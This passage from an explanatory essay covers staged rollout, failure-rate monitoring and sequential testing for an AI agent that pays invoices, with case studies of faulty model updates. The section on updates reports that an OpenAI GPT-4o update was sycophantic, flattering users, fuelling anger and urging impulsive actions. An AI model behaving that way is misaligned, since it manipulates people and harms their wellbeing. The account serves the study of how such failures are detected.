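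Aviation has a better argument for expanding in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that flight tests cannot show that a new type of aircraft will fly its whole life without a software failure. But the tests, together with evidence about how engineers built the software, may support confidence in the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for driverless cars called confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage to a conservative estimate of the chance that no failure will occur over a limited period ahead.

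The invoice owner can use the same stages but should require more than a clean record before raising the cap. Doubling the volume doubles the size of a bad day, and by Littlewood and Strigini's rule, 60 clean days give only an even chance of 60 more. The best reason to raise the cap is evidence that a bad day would be smaller than the owner had assumed. For example, staff can introduce a fault without warning the reviewers, while a separate program blocks the payments, and time how long the reviewers take to stop the agent. If the reviewers stop it within two hours, a cap of 100,000 is reasonable for causes that make up to 5% of decisions fail, since the table allows 4.8 hours. The owner could also apply each update to a tenth of the invoices at first, or train more people to reverse payments.

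A period without failures still has some value, because unusual conditions may occur during it. Each stage should last long enough to include a month-end rush and a model update. Three weeks without failures add little evidence if the suppliers and the model version stay the same.

### What the daily counts reveal

If failures are independent and occur at a steady rate, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the ratio of their variance to their mean is about 1. Suppose the agent is at full volume and makes an average of 100 wrongful payments a day, with a variance of 2,500. The ratio is then 25, and the standard deviation is 50 instead of the 10 expected for independent failures at a steady rate. Failures that arrive in batches of 25, with an average of four independent batches a day, would produce these figures. A failure rate that varies from day to day would also produce them,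 so the owner still has to find out which is the cause.

The ratio is the design effect with days as the groups. If it is 25, a day's million invoices give only as much information about the failure rate as 40,000 independent ones, even though the correlation between errors on the same day, ρ, is only 0.000024.

Chance alone moves the ratio a little. Over 30 days of independent failures, it exceeds 1.47 about 5% of the time. Volume matters too, because a company that processes few invoices on Sundays will have uneven counts even if failures are independent. The owner can correct for this by comparing each day's count with the number expected for that day's volume:

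ratio = 1/(n − 1) × Σ (count − expected)² / expected,

where n is the number of days.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply the same idea to driverless cars tested in California from December 2017 to November 2019. They count disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, and adjust for miles driven and any trend. The ratio was 1.09 for Cruise, 1.12 for Zoox, 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. Waymo's disengagements per mile fell by about 2% a month, which would be weak evidence of progress if the disengagements were independent. After Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to match the ratio, they could not distinguish the trend from zero. In such a case, they advise continuing to monitor rather than reporting progress.

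Failures can be correlated even when the ratio is near 1. The uneven agent has a ratio of about 1 in the 69% of years without a bad day. A high ratio is therefore a reason to lower the cap, but a low ratio is only a weak reason to raise it.

### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that an ordinary 5% test is valid for only one look, at a sample size chosen in advance. An owner who ran a separate 5% test on each day's results would have about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days.

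Anytime-valid tests allow the owner to check the results as often as they like. They work like a series of bets against the agent. The owner starts with $1 and each day stakes all their money on the agent being worse than its limit, at odds that are no better than fair if the agent is within it. If the agent is within its limit, the chance that the owner's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20 (Ville's inequality), so reaching $20 is good evidence that the agent is over the limit.

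Suppose the agent handles 20,000 invoices a day. At the limit of 1 in 10,000, it makes 2 wrongful payments a day on average. The owner bets on twice that rate, so each day's result multiplies the money by

(0.0002/0.0001)^k × (0.9998/0.9999)^(20,000 − k) ≈ 2^k × 0.135,

where k is the day's number of wrongful payments. On a day with five, the factor is 32 × 0.135, or 4.3. Four days might go like this:

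| Day | Wrongful payments | Factor | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.54 | $0.54 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.3 | $2.34 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.2 | $5.08 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.3 | $22 |

On the fourth day the owner can conclude that the agent is over its limit, without having decided beforehand to stop then.

The test allows today's failure rate to depend on what happened yesterday, and the owner can change the volume or the bet in response to earlier results. But whatever happened before, the expected factor for the next day must be no more than 1 if the agent is within its limit. The formula above guarantees this only if failures within a day are independent. Suppose an agent averages 2 wrongful payments a day, which is within its limit, but makes them 25 at a time. If the first batch comes within seven days, it sets off a false alarm. The chance of that is about 43%, far above the guaranteed maximum of 5%.

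A slower bet tolerates any clustering within the day. The daily factor is

1 + 0.25 × (k − 2).

The slow bet's expected value is at most 1 whenever the expected count, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 2. The same four days would bring the owner's money to only $4.59. If an agent's failures are independent and occur at twice its limit, the slow bet takes about nine days to reach $20, while the faster one takes about four. The owner could use the slow bet to test the average rate and treat a batch of 25 as a separate reason to investigate.

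A long good record also makes both bets slow to react, because little money is left by the time something changes. The usual remedy is to start a new bet every day and keep the old ones running. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, starts a new one every month for models that predict which mortgages borrowers will pay off early. Xu tests separately for a change in the number of early repayments, which happens whenever interest rates fall, and a change in how well the model's scores predict which borrowers repay early. In data from 2016 to 2025, the test for the number of repayments raised an alarm in January 2018 for two versions of a model. The test of the scores raised no alarm for either version when it was started only once. When it was restarted monthly, it indicated in April 2018 that the scores of a version nobody had updated had become less informative.

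The restarted test is more sensitive, but it will eventually give a false alarm. Xu guarantees only that false alarms come at least 20 months apart on average. The method also assumes that loans within a month are independent once the model accounts for that month's conditions. The separation helps the invoice owner because a wave of forged invoices can raise the number of wrongful payments even if the agent spots forgeries as well as before.

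### The first failure

When staff review 0.3% of payments, each wrongful payment they find represents about 333 on average. If an agent at full volume makes 100 independent wrongful payments a day, staff will find one about every three days. A finding may therefore be routine or the first sign of a bad day.

The owner should look for other failures with the same cause before updating the failure rate. An auditor counts the deviations in a sample first and asks about causes last, which is too slow for an agent that processes 41,667 invoices an hour. Suppose staff have reviewed 50,000 invoices and found one wrongful payment. One deviation in that sample still supports the limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, so an owner who only counted deviations would record it and leave the agent running. But suppose that invoice's supplier had changed its layout that morning, and 5,000 invoices a day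 use the new one. Staff pull 20 approved invoices in that layout and find that 6 were wrongly approved. At that rate, the agent will make about 1,500 wrongful payments a day from that layout alone.

The search should begin by holding payments that might share the cause. How many invoices staff then have to check depends on how many the cause can reach. To show at 95% confidence that the cause produces fewer than 1,000 wrongful payments a day, they need:

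| Invoices the cause could reach in a day | Failure rate to rule out | Clean invoices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20% | 14 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Staff have to pick these invoices at random from those the cause could already have affected. They can check 14 invoices in minutes. If they can't identify the cause, they should assume it could affect any invoice and use the last row.

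If staff find no others, the failure was probably a one-off, or at least too small to break the event limit. If they find more, the owner should record one event with all its failures. The owner needs the number of failures to calculate the average rate, and the number and sizes of events to check the event limit. If one event occurs in 200 days, the owner can conclude with 95% confidence only that events come no more often than about once every 42 days.

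Near misses belong in the same record. If a second check stops nine in ten of the agent's wrongful approvals, there are nine near misses for every wrongful payment, and they can reveal a shared cause before money leaves the company. Near misses may have different causes from wrongful payments, because the payments come from errors that the second check cannot detect.

Pan and colleagues recommend FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system), which reliability engineers have long used for hardware. Each failure gets an entry with the AI system's version, how much work it had done, how severe the failure was and what people did about it. They note that most public collections of AI incidents leave out the amount of work, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

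The record of causes can also help estimate how many remain undiscovered. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session shows a kind of failure not seen before, and the bound stays valid even when checked continuously. The bound assumes that sessions are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which fits testing before release better than live use.

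### Updates that reached everyone

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is a well-documented case of a single change causing the same failure for many users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

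In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's tests and a small user trial both gave good results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

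OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. It started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The trial was a staged release, but it could not protect users because it measured whether they liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger trial would have measured their approval more precisely without revealing the problem. An invoice owner who raised the cap because suppliers had stopped complaining would make the same mistake, since a supplier who is paid twice may not complain. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

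Problems that reach only some users can take longer to find. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in March and April 2026. One reduced how much the model reasoned by default (34 days), one contained a bug that made it forget its earlier reasoning (15 days), and one told it to write less (4 days). Each affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like general inconsistency. Anthropic at first found it hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and its internal tests did not initially reproduce the problems. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop from the instruction to write less.

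Anthropic had a similar problem the year before. *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a bug degraded a small share of one model's answers from August 5 to September 4, and that the effect grew from August 29. According to InfoQ (2025), this problem also looked like normal variation at first.

Counts for the whole system can hide such faults. If a bug doubles the failure rate for 2% of invoices, the total rises by only 2%, or 2 wrongful payments a day. So the owner should also keep separate counts for each version, supplier group and route through the software. More counts produce more false alarms, so each needs a higher threshold. For twenty separate bets, a threshold of $400 each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

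### What old evidence is worth after an update

Pan and colleagues treat every update as a repair that engineers have to test, and consider existing evidence out of date when the model, its data sources or its tools change. But discarding all the evidence after each small change would be wasteful, and might lead the system's owner to put off useful repairs.

An owner can discount the old evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object to the common practice of keeping either all of it or none. Their example is a driverless car that moves from winter to summer conditions. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% sure for each season that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000. The assessor wants to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000. Here, 1,000 winter scenarios without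 a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 summer scenarios without one, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

The calculation depends on the 90% belief, which winter driving alone cannot justify. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support it with the share of adverse scenarios, which was 14% in winter and 9% in summer. They leave software changes for future work. Such a belief is harder to defend for a new model, because it may have different weaknesses.

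Partial retesting suits a change whose effects the owner can compare directly. They run the old and new versions on the same random invoices, and staff check only those on which the two disagree. The new version's failure rate can be no higher than

old failure rate + share of invoices on which the versions disagree and the new one is wrong.

If staff find no new errors in 59,914 invoices, the second term is below 1 in 20,000 at 95% confidence. If the old version's failure rate is also below 1 in 20,000, the results support the full limit for the new version. The retest should also include every past failure and near miss, with variations, but the owner should report those results separately from the results on random invoices.

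After a change of provider or model family, the volume should usually go back to the first cap, though the owner can reuse the test invoices and the list of known causes of failure. Even after a smaller update, the count of days without a failure should restart for any cause the update could have introduced.

Shelby (2026) warns in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a provider may change a model behind an external interface without telling the owner. The contract can require notice or a fixed version. The owner can also run a few hundred invoices with known answers through the agent every day, since a sudden shift in the results suggests that something upstream has changed.

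### Tolerances for output that is wrong

British banks already have to limit the harm from a single disruption. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, requires each firm to set impact tolerances for its important services. The PRA's *Impact tolerances* defines a tolerance as the most disruption a firm can accept, measured in time and, where appropriate, in the number or value of transactions. Firms must assume that the disruption will happen, regardless of its likelihood. A tolerance is therefore very similar to the part of the owner's event limit that covers size.

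But these tolerances mainly concern services that stop. Shelby points out that an AI system can keep answering on time while its answers get worse, making the service "continuously available and continuously wrong". A monitor that checks only whether the system responds will not detect this. Shelby proposes that firms extend their tolerances to correctness and decide in advance how bad the output must be before the service counts as failed.

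The invoice owner could treat the agent as failed and switch to a fallback when its failure rate reaches 0.1% at the full volume of 1,000,000 invoices a day, since a day at that rate produces 1,000 wrongful payments. Shelby argues that a documented fallback without resources is not a control, and this fallback would lack resources if the clerks who used to check invoices had left. The company is unlikely to have enough clerks to handle every invoice, so the owner should decide beforehand which payments can wait, and practise the switch.

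The proposal is a framework with invented examples, and Shelby acknowledges that firms will find it hard to monitor models whose internals they cannot see. Official practice still focuses mainly on outages. The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 resilience test, but it presents them as cyber incidents that disrupt services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

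### Stopping too readily and too late

Suppose stopping the agent for an hour costs the company $20,000 in late fees and overtime. If an event with a 5% failure rate is under way, another hour of operation produces about 2,080 wrongful payments. These cost about $227,000, at $10 for each of the first 1,000 and $200 for each one after that. Stopping is therefore worthwhile if the chance that an event is under way is above about 9%. An owner who waits until they are 95% sure will lose far more on average than one who sometimes stops the agent unnecessarily.

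Stopping at every failure would also be a mistake. At full volume, the steady agent would trigger a stop about every three days with a 0.3% review, and staff who have seen fifty false alarms may ignore the next. Each stop also sends work to tired clerks, who make errors too, and delays payments that small suppliers may need. Going back to an old version can also cause new problems, which is partly why OpenAI took a day over its rollback.

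The costs of acting late are harder to budget for. Customers may leave, and Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic owes much of its recent success to the loyalty of developers, the people its faulty updates affected. The PRA recognises that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm can't be sure its data are correct.

Partial stops avoid much of this dilemma. Waymo kept its cars on city streets when it took them off freeways, and the invoice owner can hold invoices with one layout while the agent handles the rest. Pan and colleagues suggest responses that grow with the severity of the risk, from extra logging to requiring a person's approval to isolating the system. The owner should set the triggers in advance and let whoever is on duty stop the agent without asking permission. If a fault affects every invoice at full volume, 86 seconds is too short for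 anyone to react, so the owner must rely on the automatic cap.
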